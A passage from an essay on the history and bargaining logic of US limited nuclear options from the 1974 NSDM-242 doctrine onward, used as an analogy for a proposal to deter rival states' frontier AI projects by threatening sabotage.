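# Limited nuclear options and calibrated strikes as bargaining signals, from the 1974 doctrine to sabotage of AI projects

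## Limited nuclear options and the problem they were meant to solve

A limited nuclear option is a planned nuclear strike, far smaller than a general attack, meant to persuade an enemy to stop. The attacker destroys a few targets, holds back most of its weapons, and counts on the enemy to notice both the restraint and the threat of more. In January 1974 President Richard Nixon ordered American planners to prepare such strikes, and some version of the idea has been part of American nuclear policy since.

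No state has tried a limited nuclear strike on an opponent able to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Nobody knows from experience whether a small strike can persuade such an opponent to stop, or whether the opponent would see only a nuclear attack and retaliate with full force. A 2025 proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction raises much the same question. Under the proposal, states would deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. Those bids would rely on frontier AI projects. A frontier AI project is an organisation's effort to build the most capable AI systems, including its staff, data centres and trained models. If a rival continued with such a project despite the threat, could a small act of sabotage, with more damaging attacks held in reserve, persuade it to stop?

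### Coercion, with Berlin as the example

West Berlin is a useful example for explaining the terms. During the Cold War it was a Western enclave deep inside communist East Germany, and its American, British and French garrisons could not have held it for long against the Soviet army. In 1961 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was pressing the Western powers to leave. Suppose he had closed the road linking the city to West Germany.

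Before the road closes, the American aim is deterrence, which means persuading an opponent not to start something. In *Report by Dean Acheson*, a paper on the 1961 crisis, the former secretary of state attributed the city's safety to the fear that interfering with it would bring war between the United States and the Soviet Union. After the road closes, the aim is compellence, which means persuading an opponent to stop or undo something already under way. Coercion covers both deterrence and compellence. The economist Thomas Schelling proposed the word "compellence" in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, because English had no settled term for the more active kind of threat.

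Schelling explained why compellence is usually harder than deterrence. A state that deters can set a trip-wire and wait, forever if all goes well. A state that compels has to move first and keep up the pressure until the other side gives way, so it needs a form of pressure that it can itself endure. It has to set a deadline, since otherwise the opponent can always comply tomorrow, and the deadline has to leave enough time to comply. It also has to make clear what it wants. Everybody understood what the garrison in West Berlin was there to resist, but if the same soldiers had marched into East Berlin to force a concession, Moscow would have had to guess how far they meant to go. The opponent must also believe that the pressure will end once he complies, or he has no reason to comply. A limited nuclear strike in the middle of a war has to meet all of these requirements, and sabotage of an AI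 project that is already running has to meet most of them.

Denial means making an opponent's aim physically unreachable, whatever the opponent chooses. When Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin in 1948, Western aircraft flew in food and coal so that the city could hold out whether or not Moscow relented. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of the same book, Schelling wrote that brute force succeeds when a state uses it, while the power to hurt succeeds best when a state holds it in reserve. In practice, one bomb can both deny and hurt. Schelling noted that the early German raids of 1940 were pure violence to Londoners but a cause of inefficiency to Churchill's government, because they made people late for work or afraid to go. The owner of a sabotaged data centre might likewise see the attack as a warning or merely as a delay.

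Resolve is how much cost or risk a state will bear to get its way. Opponents cannot observe it directly, which is why Acheson described the Berlin crisis as a "test of will" and treated the fate of the city as secondary. Escalation is a rise in the scale, kind or geographic reach of a conflict, as when a skirmish on the Berlin road becomes a battle in Germany and then a nuclear war. American leaders had thought about the steps in between. In a letter of October 1961, now in CIA (1961) files, they set out four successive courses of action for a Berlin crisis and asked the military how it would control the "selective nuclear attacks" included in the fourth. The small nuclear strike was therefore an old idea by 1974, but planners lacked a worked-out plan for one at the level of the central strategic forces.

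### The credibility problem

By the late 1960s each superpower could destroy the other even after absorbing a surprise attack. This condition is called mutual assured destruction. Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente* credits the acronym MAD to Donald Brennan of the Hudson Institute, a research organisation. The official American term, "assured destruction", came from Robert McNamara, secretary of defence from 1961 to 1968. In his "Mutual Deterrence" speech, McNamara (1967) defined it as a reliable ability to inflict unacceptable damage on any aggressor at any point in a nuclear exchange. He said that American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, averaging over a megaton each, and that 400 of them would kill more than a third of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry.

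The threat to destroy Soviet cities was believable enough as a reply to an all-out attack on the United States, but much less so as a reply to a closed road to Berlin. If an American president carried it out over Berlin, the surviving Soviet missiles would destroy American cities, and a Soviet leader who understood this might reasonably bet that the president would not act. James Schlesinger described this problem to senators in June 1973, shortly before he became secretary of defence. In testimony quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Solution to Counterforce* (1974), he said that a United States relying only on assured destruction would have to destroy Soviet cities to honour its pledge to NATO, and would lose its own as a result. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, made the same complaint about the war plans in *Nuclear Policy*, a memorandum to the president.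 The military had drawn up the plans when American forces were vastly superior, and they still required a major attack on the Soviet Union although the two arsenals were now roughly equal.

A government can make a threat more believable by removing its own alternatives. Schelling compared this to burning the bridge behind an army, since an enemy who knows that the army cannot retreat has to expect a fight. A government can also threaten something small enough that a sane government might actually do it, which is the approach behind limited nuclear options. The two methods conflict. Schelling thought the Pentagon was right to want many options, but he called some options "an embarrassment" because an opponent will expect a government to take the easy way out if it has one. Having a small nuclear option may therefore make a president's small threat more credible but weaken the credibility of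 the large one.

The problem was probably less serious than its exponents claimed. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President John F. Kennedy announced that a single nuclear missile launched from Cuba would bring a "full retaliatory response" on the Soviet Union. The threat was wildly disproportionate and contradicted Kennedy's policy of measured replies, yet Schelling judged it not entirely incredible. An opponent can fear a catastrophe without being sure it will happen. In a July 1974 article, which Senator Edmund Muskie placed in the Congressional Record (Muskie 1974, *Counterforce Strategy*), the political scientists Ted Greenwood and Michael Nacht also doubted that allies cared much about the details of targeting. They thought the American guarantee to Europe and Japan rested mainly on political and economic ties, and then on the overall size of the nuclear force. West Berlin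 remained in Western hands throughout, but that alone does not show which threat, if any, kept it there.

### From massive retaliation to the SIOP

The threat of all-out attack had begun as a way to save money. In January 1954 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles (1954) complained in *The Evolution of Foreign Policy* that security was costing more than $50 billion a year and that meeting every communist move on the spot would mean preparing to fight everywhere from the Arctic to the tropics. He proposed to rely on "massive retaliatory power" and to respond at places and with means of America's own choosing. At the time, Soviet forces could do far less harm to the United States than American bombers could do to the Soviet Union, so the United States could make the threat at little risk to itself.

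As the Soviet arsenal grew, McNamara looked for an alternative to destroying cities in a nuclear war. In his "No Cities" speech at Ann Arbor, Michigan, McNamara (1962) said that the main aim should be to destroy the enemy's forces, not its civilians. The United States would keep enough striking power in reserve to destroy Soviet society, which he argued would give Moscow the strongest possible reason to spare American cities. Limited options follow the same logic on a much smaller scale, in which a state strikes some targets, spares others, and uses the threat of its remaining force to persuade the enemy.

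Marshal Vasily Sokolovskii, whom the Federation of American Scientists quoted, called McNamara's speech evidence of "preparation for a preventive war". His reading had some basis, since an attacker who strikes first would also aim at missiles. His public denunciation is weak evidence of what Soviet leaders privately believed, but it shows how easily an announcement of restraint can be read as a threat. The speech also caused a furore in the United States, where people feared that talk of limited war made nuclear use more likely, and McNamara soon played the idea down, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *McNamara's "No Cities" Speech* (2011). The Federation's explanation for the doctrine was that the United States had bought more missiles than there were cities to aim them at.

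Assured destruction then became the public doctrine, but it was never quite the war plan. McNamara's staff used it to decide how many weapons to buy, Greenwood and Nacht pointed out, and kept that question apart from what a president would do in a war. The plan itself was the Single Integrated Operational Plan, or SIOP. It began in the early 1960s as one massive strike on the Soviet bloc, and under Kennedy's administration it turned into a set of five options. The historian William Burr (2005), in *The Nixon Administration, the SIOP, and the Search for Limited Nuclear Options*, collected the declassified figures for 1971:

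| Option | Targets | Weapons | Installations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-emptive | Nuclear forces outside cities, and top command centres | 3,200 | 1,700 |
| Pre-emptive | The same, plus conventional forces outside cities | 3,500 | 2,200 |
| Pre-emptive | All of these, plus nuclear forces in cities and 70 per cent of urban industry | 4,200 | 6,500 |
| Retaliatory | Nuclear and conventional forces outside cities, and top command centres | 3,200 | 2,100 |
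| Retaliatory | All of these, plus nuclear forces in cities and 70 per cent of urban industry | 4,000 | 6,400 |

Some installations stood so close together that one weapon could destroy several, so the largest attacks used fewer weapons than they had targets. The options differed little in size, with the smallest using about three quarters as many weapons as the largest. A president had some flexibility, and could also hold back the strikes on command centres in Moscow or Beijing or spare a whole country such as Poland or Romania. But the plan offered a president facing a closed road to Berlin no option below 3,200 weapons, and it is hard to see how a Soviet leader under attack would have recognised that as moderation.

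Nixon and Kissinger heard their first SIOP briefing on 27 January 1969, a week after the inauguration. According to Burr's *The Limits of Limited Nuclear War*, a National Security Council staff member recalled that the president was "appalled". By mid-February Kissinger was talking about "smaller packages" of nuclear weapons, and by 1970 he was calling the SIOP the "horror strategy".

The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected at once that the parts of the SIOP supported one another and would not work piecemeal. If the United States struck a few Soviet missile bases, they argued, Moscow might launch its other exposed weapons before a second strike could reach them, and those weapons could destroy the American forces that the rest of the plan depended on. At a meeting that year Kissinger wondered how anyone could rationally decide to kill 80 million people, and whether a limited strike would really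 bring an all-out reply. R. Jack Smith, the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, thought it would: "Once nuclear weapons start landing, the response is likely to be irrational." The two men were partly addressing different questions, since Kissinger was arguing that an all-out reply would be senseless, while Smith doubted that the decision would be rational.

By January 1972 a committee under Kissinger had come to believe that presidents should have smaller nuclear options, though it admitted that it had no reliable evidence that the Soviets planned to answer a limited strike with a limited one. At about the same time, Defence Secretary Melvin Laird ordered a review of targeting, which led to the 1974 directives.

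### Schlesinger's public case

Schlesinger disclosed the change of targeting policy to reporters in January 1974 and set out the reasons in his annual report of 4 March, which Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Schlesinger's Limited Nuclear Options* (2006) excerpts at length. The Soviet Union, he wrote, could now attack selected targets other than cities. If it did, a president with only massive options would have to choose between doing nothing and launching an attack that would bring the destruction of American cities in return. Schlesinger credited the Kennedy administration with the formula that the country needed alternatives to "suicide or surrender", and said the need had grown since. He acknowledged that Americans themselves found it hard to believe they would carry out assured destruction in reply to a limited attack that killed relatively few civilians, so an opponent might well test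 them in a crisis.

Schlesinger gave the example of a Soviet strike that destroyed the American submarine base at Groton, Connecticut. He thought the president should be able to destroy the Soviet base at Murmansk in return and stop there, with the forces that could destroy Soviet cities still in reserve. In a sympathetic account, *James Schlesinger's Lifelong Creed of Public Service and the Schlesinger Doctrine*, Keith Payne (2019) notes that Schlesinger wanted options using as few as a "handful" of weapons, where earlier ones had used thousands. Schlesinger presented these options as a way to prevent war, since an enemy who knew that the United States had a usable reply would be less tempted to try a small attack.

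The formula was more persuasive than accurate, since the SIOP already had options that left cities off the target list. The SIOP's real defect was the size of its options. The Groton example was also the weaker half of the case. Burr records that in 1969 Smith had called a limited Soviet missile attack on the United States the "least likely contingency". A war over Berlin or some other part of Europe was easier to imagine, and the credibility problem was sharper there, but using a limited option in that war might well have meant that the United States used nuclear weapons first.

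Greenwood and Nacht summarised the critics' case. Critics feared that smaller strikes would make nuclear war easier to contemplate and therefore more likely, and would tempt leaders in a crisis to use a ready-made military plan when they should be negotiating. They also doubted that anyone could keep such a war small, because many military targets are in or near cities and even a low-level attack might kill enough people to start the general war it was supposed to prevent.

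## The planning documents of 1973–1974 and the doubts recorded in them

The policy that Schlesinger disclosed in January 1974 followed two years of secret work. A Pentagon panel outlined it in 1972, an interagency working group reviewed it in 1973, Nixon ordered it on 17 January 1974, and Schlesinger sent the military detailed instructions in April. The planning papers were not meant for the public, and they record more uncertainty than Schlesinger expressed in public.

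### From the Foster panel to Nixon's order

Laird put John S. Foster, the Pentagon's director of research and engineering, in charge of the panel. Nixon had complained every year about having only massive options, but Burr gives a second reason why the search for smaller strikes began when it did. The United States had been fitting its missiles with multiple warheads as a hedge against Soviet missile defences. Washington and Moscow were about to sign an agreement that more or less banned such defences, so thousands of those warheads would need new targets.

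By mid-1972 Foster's panel had sketched attacks of every size. The smallest would use a few weapons to answer a Soviet attack in kind, to gain an advantage in a local battle, or to signal that general war was close. If general war came anyway, the panel wanted to destroy whatever the Soviet Union would need to recover. Philip Odeen of the National Security Council staff, whose summaries Burr published, told Kissinger that a limited option might "stop the war quickly and at a low level of destruction". In January 1973 Odeen also warned him of "important gaps". One was that the analysis lacked detail on limited and regional strikes, the reason the White House had wanted a new policy.

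Kissinger ordered an interagency review in February 1973 through National Security Study Memorandum 169 (NSSM 169). Odeen had recommended that a member of the council's staff lead it, but Foster did, so he was reviewing his own panel's ideas. Officials from the State Department, the CIA and the Joint Staff also took part. The *Summary Report of the Inter-Agency Working Group on NSSM 169*, completed in June 1973 and later published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, found the new policy "both desirable and feasible". The group thought the forces already in the 1974 budget could carry it out to a useful degree, although detailed planning would take about two years.

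The group looked for occasions when a president might want a limited strike. The obvious one was a limited nuclear attack by the Soviet Union. The group added that using nuclear weapons first, on a limited scale, might sometimes be the best course "in the face of grim alternatives". A study team in the secretary of defence's office wrote five case studies of local wars to test the idea. The group concluded from these that limited options would not in themselves give either side more reason to launch a large attack. American officials thus reached a conclusion about Soviet behaviour by working through scenarios that other American officials had written.

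In its report, the group expected control to be harder and the risks greater if the violence was on a large scale, if the attacks hit a superpower's homeland, or if they hit strategic nuclear forces. Schlesinger's example of Groton and Murmansk involved strikes on both superpowers' homelands.

Kissinger sent Nixon a draft order in January 1974. In his covering memorandum, he wrote that no president had issued guidance on how to plan for a nuclear conflict, and that the new options would control escalation by setting "clear boundaries on the scale of the attack". He asked permission to sign the order himself. Nixon approved the order but wrote on the memorandum, "RN will sign."

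The result was National Security Decision Memorandum 242 (NSDM-242). Nixon called for "a wide range of limited nuclear employment options" that the United States could use alongside political measures and conventional forces. He also required limits on the violence that "can be clearly and credibly communicated to the enemy" (quoted in National Institute for Public Policy, 2022). The Alexander Hamilton Society's *The Lost Logic of Limited Nuclear Options* highlights the order's provisions for ending the war early, holding some enemy targets hostage, and giving the enemy chances to reconsider. Under the terms Kissinger had described to Nixon, the first set of options was due within three months, with a review every quarter after that.

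### Four classes of attack

Schlesinger issued his instructions to the Joint Chiefs on 3 April 1974, in the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Policy Guidance for the Employment of Nuclear Weapons* (1974). He adopted the four classes of attack option that the working group had proposed.

| Class | What it would attack | When planners would prepare it |
|---|---|---|
| Major attack options | The Soviet Union and its allies, or China and its allies, on a massive scale | In peacetime |
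| Selected attack options | One region or one type of military target, on a moderate scale | In peacetime, as detachable parts of a major option |
| Limited nuclear options | A generally smaller set of fixed targets, inside tighter boundaries | In peacetime, during a crisis or during the war |
| Regional nuclear options | Attacking enemy forces and their local support, using weapons already in the region | In outline beforehand, in detail shortly before use |

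The major options were roughly the old SIOP under a new name. The selected options divided the military part of that plan into pieces a president could order separately. One piece covered Soviet nuclear forces able to reach the United States, for example, and another covered the aircraft that threatened NATO. Limited options did not have to be part of any larger plan. The working group admitted that the lines between the classes were blurred, and its members disagreed about whether regional options should be a class at all. Some feared that European allies would see regional options as a plan to fight a nuclear war in Europe without using America's own strategic forces.

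Schlesinger gave limited nuclear options three purposes. The first was to show the Soviet Union or China that a local conflict involved vital American interests. The second was to give American and allied forces the upper hand in that conflict and hinder further enemy operations. The third was to respond to limited nuclear attacks on the United States, its allies or its forces.

These purposes can require different strikes. If the president only wants to show that the United States cares about the outcome, almost any target that Soviet leaders notice will do, and a small one is safer. To gain the upper hand in a battle, he has to destroy enough of the enemy's army or air force to affect the fighting, which is denial as much as coercion. Schlesinger did not rank the purposes. Burr observes that the guidance is detailed about major and selected options but discusses limited ones only in general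 terms, perhaps because plausible examples were hard to invent.

### How a limited strike was supposed to work

Suppose Soviet divisions had invaded Iran and an American president had destroyed four Soviet airfields supporting them. Losing the airfields would slow the invasion a little, but the larger purpose of the strike would be to convince Soviet leaders that continuing would do them more harm than Iran was worth.

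For this to work, Soviet leaders must first be able to see where the attack stops. An escalation boundary is a visible limit on a strike, such as its region or type of target, that is meant to show them. Schlesinger's guidance called for plans with "clearly defined boundaries", which he said were "intended to signal to the enemy our desire to keep the war limited". In this case, the strike might be limited to airfields within 300 kilometres of the Iranian border. But Soviet leaders would know only that four nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil. They would have to guess the boundary that planners in Nebraska had set from those four explosions, without knowing whether a fifth weapon was on its way.

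Next, the attacker spares what the enemy values most. Soviet leaders would still have their oil industry, their cities and most of their armed forces, and they would know that the United States could destroy what they had left. The guidance described this as holding targets hostage. Destroying a target ends its usefulness for bargaining, so an attacker trying to coerce has to spare targets that it would hit early if it were trying to win.

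Somebody on the other side also has to be able to stop the war, so the guidance called for options that spared the enemy's highest command posts and the sensors and communications its leaders would need "to discern the nature of U S attacks". Without radar, they might not know that only four weapons were coming, and without communications, they could not order their own forces to hold back.

The last requirement is that the weapons the attacker withholds to threaten further damage survive for as long as the bargaining lasts. Schlesinger called this "trans-attack stability", and the NSSM 169 working group proposed a reserve, the "swing force", drawn from bombers, land-based missiles and submarines. If Soviet forces could find and destroy the withheld weapons, the American threat would weaken as the negotiations went on, and the president would have a growing reason to use those weapons while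 he still had them.

These four requirements apply to any state that does a little damage in order to threaten more, whether or not it uses nuclear weapons. The state needs a limit that its opponent can recognise, something valuable left to threaten, an opponent able to understand and comply, and a threat that lasts.

The guidance was inconsistent about sparing enemy command. In its annexes, the selected options against aircraft and ground forces threatening NATO put the Soviet national government and military command off limits. The option against Soviet nuclear forces able to reach the United States listed those same command centres as targets, along with the sensors and communications that would let Soviet leaders launch in time. They stayed in the plan unless the president chose to spare them. Destroying command centres makes military sense in an attack meant to disarm the enemy, because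 it can prevent anyone from ordering a reply, but it also removes the people an attack meant to persuade would need to influence.

The working group wrote that its approach "assumes the participants have limits in terms of their objectives" and in the losses they will accept to achieve them. The United States would show restraint while convincing the opponent that continuing would take him past his limits. The members warned that "such a concept may not work" if the enemy is "willing to suffer any losses" or "lacks the means to pause and reconsider". For that reason, the policy prepared the means for controlled strikes without committing a president to use them.

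The assumption and the reservation both leave out the important case of an enemy that has limits and the means to pause, but still misreads the strike as the start of something larger. Elsewhere, according to Burr, the group's report did acknowledge that an adversary might take a limited attack as a signal either to stop fighting or to escalate, and that there was "no guarantee that escalation can be controlled". The group still considered controlling escalation the "most promising means" of limiting damage.

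### Would Moscow recognise a limited strike?

Several officials close to the subject thought that limited strikes would not work as intended. In 1969 Ivan Selin, a civilian analyst at the Pentagon, said that the Soviets were "not apt to make a discriminating attack" themselves. General John C. Meyer, who commanded the Strategic Air Command and would have had to carry out many of the strikes, discussed possible options with a visitor from the arms control agency in April 1973. According to the visitor's record, which Burr published, Meyer doubted that the Soviets would see "as limited" any attack of more than a few missiles, particularly during a crisis. His doubt deserves more weight than most because he did not oppose the work, and his own staff had been studying such options. His concern was practical, about how many missiles a frightened observer would count as few.

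Kissinger discussed the draft order on 9 August 1973 with the Verification Panel, a National Security Council committee he chaired. The State Department's Office of the Historian has published the record as *Minutes of Verification Panel Meeting*. William Colby, speaking for the CIA, said the Soviets meant to strike first and on a large scale, initially in Europe, as soon as they saw signs that the United States was about to use nuclear weapons. If the United States had a limited concept, Colby said, it should tell them, because otherwise they might react automatically to something they had misunderstood. Kissinger replied that he did not believe they had an unlimited urge to escalate: "I think they will be looking for excuses not ..." Colby answered that they could still escalate through a misunderstanding.

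Kissinger and Colby may both have been right, since Kissinger was talking about motives and Colby about procedures. A Soviet leader could badly want an excuse to stop and still receive it too late, after his forces had acted on their standing plans.

Colby's advice to tell the Soviets was awkward to follow. Seymour Weiss of the State Department pointed out at the same meeting that controlled escalation needed "some sort of commonality of views with the Soviets", but that whatever Washington told Moscow to achieve it would cause trouble with allies and the public. Kissinger, by contrast, promised Nixon in a memorandum that the presidential guidance would stay secret and that departments would describe it as a refinement of existing policy. The working group had at least asked the State Department to plan public or private explanations for potential adversaries. Moscow learned more from Schlesinger's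 remarks to reporters that January than from any of this, although Burr describes the remarks as spontaneous.

There was a more basic difficulty than secrecy. Kissinger told the August meeting that the United States wanted the Soviets "to think that the situation might get out of hand" and also wanted "to persuade them not to let it get out of hand". He did not explain how one strike could convey both messages. Brigadier General Jasper Welch, who briefed the meeting on the options, said that the attack had to go no further than its purpose required and that the "tough point" was working out the enemy's objectives. An American planner who misjudged those objectives could not know how much damage would be enough.

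### How small is too small?

Kissinger found many of the options too timid, according to a 1974 Pentagon memorandum quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Too Mild a Nuclear Option*. He thought that a nuclear strike had to have "a decisive military effect" to convince the enemy to stop, and that too mild a strike would probably lead the enemy "to persevere, or respond tit for tat, or both". The Federation treats this as a hesitation he soon got over, but Kissinger had been asking for small options since 1969, so it seems more likely that he was disappointed with the ones he was offered.

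On 2 December 1974 the Strategic Air Command briefed Schlesinger on a limited strike against Soviet oil supplies. The plan already kept casualties away from the targets low, and the briefing suggested reducing them further with smaller warheads and single-warhead missiles. The U.S. Defense Department's notes of the meeting, *Limited Nuclear Option (LNO) Discussion* (1974), record Schlesinger's instruction to "constrain unnecessary casualties" so that the Soviets would have less incentive to escalate in retaliation.

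A planner can partly satisfy both men with a strike that does great military damage but kills few people, and a strike on oil supplies was presumably meant to do this. Meyer's remark suggests that planners had few such options. If more than a few missiles would look like general war, they had to find a few targets whose loss would be decisive, and a superpower does not have many of those. The working group had offered only a general formula, which did not resolve this problem. It wanted strikes with enough force "to check the enemy long enough for our political process" to end the war, and it warned that more force might make the enemy enlarge the conflict to improve his bargaining position.

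### Would the options make nuclear war more likely?

Burr reports that in 1969 the Joint Chiefs had not only defended the SIOP as a single whole but also argued against small strikes on two other grounds. They expected the whole American arsenal to lose some of its deterrent value if Moscow learned that Washington was thinking about such strikes. They also argued that a small strike would lead the Soviets to put their nuclear forces on higher alert, which would make any later American strike harder. The Chiefs had an institutional interest in keeping their plan as it was, but their argument about alerts has force, because a pause meant to let an enemy reconsider also gives him time to disperse his bombers.

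Kissinger's review committee had worried in January 1972 that the ability to carry out limited strikes would make them "more tempting" in a crisis. It advised using them only over vital interests, and only after taking steps to guard against escalation, such as sending messages on the hotline to Moscow and strictly avoiding anything that would weaken the Soviet leadership's control of its weapons.

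The fullest dissent came from Winston Lord, who directed the State Department's planning staff and was one of Kissinger's closest advisers. In a paper of 3 December 1973, drafted by members of his staff, Lord accepted that flexibility was useful. But he thought that the endless production of plans came "very close to regarding the use of nuclear weapons as routine", and that limited strikes on Soviet territory carried "incalculable risks". He also warned that if the policy succeeded in teaching Moscow the rules, the Soviets might turn out to be better at "a tit-for-tat nuclear game", which would make the United States easier to exploit. Kissinger wrote on the paper, "Good paper though I disagree with much of it."

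Most critics of limited options feared that the Soviets would refuse to fight a limited nuclear war. Lord's question raised the less familiar objection that they might agree to one and win it. They would have the advantage in every round if they could bear the loss of a few bases more calmly than an American president could.

General Richard Yudkin of the Air Force was among the policy's optimists. In a 1969 speech included in Burr's collection, he granted that the first nuclear explosions would increase the pressure for an all-out attack. But he argued that the pressure against one would remain stronger in both Moscow and Washington, because each government would know that it was choosing its own destruction. Yudkin had no more evidence than the sceptics, but his argument suggests that leaders facing destruction might improvise restraint that their staffs had never planned. The committee's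 admission that nobody had found Soviet plans for a limited reply was therefore not conclusive.

Schlesinger answered the critics that even a small chance of stopping a nuclear war early was worth planning for. Harold Brown, who became secretary of defence under President Jimmy Carter in 1977, was more pessimistic. He said publicly that he was not persuaded that a controlled use of strategic weapons could be kept from growing into a full exchange, but he too thought that the United States had to be able to try.

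This defence is sound if the plans affect only what happens after the first nuclear weapon explodes, which the critics denied. Suppose that nine in ten nuclear conflicts would become general wars without limited options, and eight in ten with them. The options would then reduce the danger of general war as long as they made the first use of nuclear weapons less than an eighth more likely. If they made it a quarter more likely, they would increase the danger. Nobody in the 1970s could estimate either effect, so each side in effect assumed that one of them was close to zero. Schlesinger also claimed that usable replies would deter limited attacks and so make first use less likely. If that were true, both effects would favour the options.

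### What the planners produced

At the August 1973 meeting, Vice-Admiral John P. Weinel of the Joint Staff promised that the new plans would be complete 730 days after the president approved the policy, which put the deadline in January 1976. By mid-1975 Kissinger had lost patience. Burr reports that he told a group of arms control experts that "the SIOP is still the same" and that the military had only given the Strategic Air Command's headquarters "some theoretical planning capability". Planners finished the revised war plan, SIOP-5, in early 1976. It consisted mainly of large attacks that were no use for signalling.

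Burr attributes some of the failure to Pentagon planners who stalled and questioned whether civilians should be involved in targeting. The policy was also to blame, because the same documents required both limited strikes and a new, complicated way of destroying the Soviet Union's ability to recover from a general war. The second task suited the existing planning system, with its long target lists and measurements of damage, and seems to have absorbed much of the effort.

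Carter's administration reviewed the policy in 1977. In *Nuclear Weapons Employment Doctrine* (1977), the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who had opposed small strikes eight years earlier, advised keeping both NSDM-242 and limited options. In an August memorandum to Carter, held by the National Security Archive, Brown called NSDM-242 "a major step" because it had created the first single policy for strategic and regional nuclear weapons and had given civilian leaders a larger part in the planning. But the review found that the United States had only part of the capability to carry out its doctrine, and that the exercises the policy called for had never taken place.

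The working group had written in 1973 that the system would not be fully effective unless the president and his advisers took part in peacetime exercises, because they would have to choose among the options during a crisis. Four years later, the people who would make that choice had not practised sending the signal. The system's endurance was another weakness. A targeting memorandum also held by the National Security Archive states that "very few" of the aims connected with withheld strikes and long exchanges were achievable unless both the weapons and the command systems could last.

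Carter replaced NSDM-242 in July 1980 with Presidential Directive 59 (PD-59). The memorandum accompanying the draft that May (National Security Archive, 1980) described "a strong thread of continuity with our past deterrence doctrine", including nuclear support for allies. The new emphasis was on flexibility, which was to come from better staff work and a gradual increase in reserve forces. PD-59 kept the idea of controlled strikes backed by a reserve and tried to improve the planning and forces needed to carry them out. Carter's officials gave less importance to the economic targets that had complicated SIOP-5.

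Very small options eventually entered the war plans. Burr put them at between 2 and 120 weapons during George W. Bush's presidency, close to what Kissinger had wanted. Elbridge Colby nevertheless judged in *The Need for Limited Nuclear Options* that the United States had developed the means to control a nuclear conflict "only unevenly and imperfectly" during the Cold War. When the Cold War ended, US forces still reflected, above all, the need to deliver one devastating blow. Elbridge Colby, a grandson of William Colby, now runs policy at the Pentagon.

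### What the Soviets said and planned

In public, Soviet officials insisted that any war with the United States would escalate quickly, and Soviet military theorists called limited nuclear conflict unlikely and unstable. These statements are poor evidence of what Soviet leaders would have done, because a government that wants to discourage limited strikes has reason to threaten an unlimited response whether or not it intends one.

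Soviet military planning is better evidence, and it mostly supported the same conclusion. The NSSM 169 working group reported that Soviet doctrine called for nuclear attacks across the whole European theatre if Moscow believed that NATO was about to launch its own. The doctrine did not specify whether the United States would be hit at the same time. American preparations for a small strike in Europe might therefore have provoked a very large Soviet strike first. But Burr notes that the group had also seen Warsaw Pact planning papers and reports of command exercises suggesting that Moscow might be developing limited strategies of its own, a finding the group hedged carefully.

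In his order, Nixon had also asked the CIA to study foreign reactions, and the agency delivered its study on 1 August 1974. Fritz Ermarth, the intelligence officer who directed it, expected the Soviets to become more capable of limited nuclear operations whatever they thought about controlling them. He believed they might use this capability in Europe or against China but, as Burr summarises the study, thought them less likely to adopt limited strikes between the Soviet Union and the United States. That judgement was discouraging for any American plan to hit a few targets on Soviet soil, since the plan would depend on Moscow responding in a way its own planners had not prepared for.

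After the Cold War, researchers at the BDM Corporation interviewed former Soviet officers for the Pentagon. One of them, General Andrian Danilevich, described a 1972 exercise in which Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, had to press a button to launch missiles with dummy warheads. Danilevich recalled that Brezhnev trembled and asked his defence minister whether this was definitely an exercise. The story somewhat supports Kissinger's belief that Soviet leaders would look for reasons not to escalate, but it does not show what Brezhnev would have ordered if American warheads had been exploding on Soviet territory and he had a plan for massive retaliation in front of him.

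### American, Russian and Chinese doctrine in 2025 and 2026

The United States still plans for limited nuclear use. On 3 March 2026, Elbridge Colby told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the Pentagon would not write a new Nuclear Posture Review, the usual public statement of nuclear policy, because the 2018 one was good enough (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *U.S. Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review*, 2026). The 2018 document called for low-yield warheads on a small number of submarine missiles, to counter "any mistaken perception of an exploitable 'gap'" in America's ability to deter regional attacks. This is Schlesinger's 1974 argument applied to a different weapon. The Federation of American Scientists' analysis, *2018 Nuclear Posture Review*, objected that the new warhead would blur the line between strategic and smaller weapons. The objection is relevant to the visible boundary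 that Schlesinger's guidance required, because an enemy who detects a missile launched from a submarine cannot tell the size of its warhead until it explodes.

Colby is also leading a less formal "nuclear strategy review". The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) cites an August report by NBC News that he wants to put less emphasis on damage limitation, meaning a massive strike to destroy an opponent's nuclear forces before they can inflict their full damage. The 1973 working group had recommended something similar. It had little confidence that attacks on Soviet missiles would keep damage low, and proposed to limit damage by controlling escalation instead.

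Russia's current doctrine is the decree on nuclear deterrence that President Vladimir Putin approved in November 2024. It allows Russia to use nuclear weapons in response to a conventional attack that critically threatens the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus. Under the decree, nuclear deterrence is also meant to prevent escalation once a war has begun and to end the fighting on terms acceptable to Russia. This aim is close to that of NSDM-242, but the decree does not describe a limited strike or explain how an opponent should recognise one.

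China, by contrast, has long pledged not to use nuclear weapons first at any time or under any circumstances, and its government repeated the pledge in a November 2025 white paper on arms control. The pledge rules out starting a nuclear exchange with a limited strike, but it does not specify how large China's response to one would be. On this question, Ermarth supposed in the 1974 study that Beijing would be interested in restrained use, given what an unlimited exchange would do to China, but found no evidence that Chinese planners had prepared for it.

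## What bargaining theory says about small strikes

In August 1973 Kissinger wanted Soviet leaders to fear that a nuclear war might get out of hand, but he also wanted to keep it under control. Bargaining theorists associate these aims with two different methods of coercion. In brinkmanship, a state raises the shared risk that a crisis will slip out of control and hopes that its opponent will find the danger intolerable first. In limited retaliation, a state inflicts damage in deliberate stages so that its opponent believes its threat to inflict more. A strike on four Soviet airfields could work in either way, but limited retaliation requires leaders to stay in control of events, while brinkmanship requires a real chance that they will lose control.

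### Danger and damage

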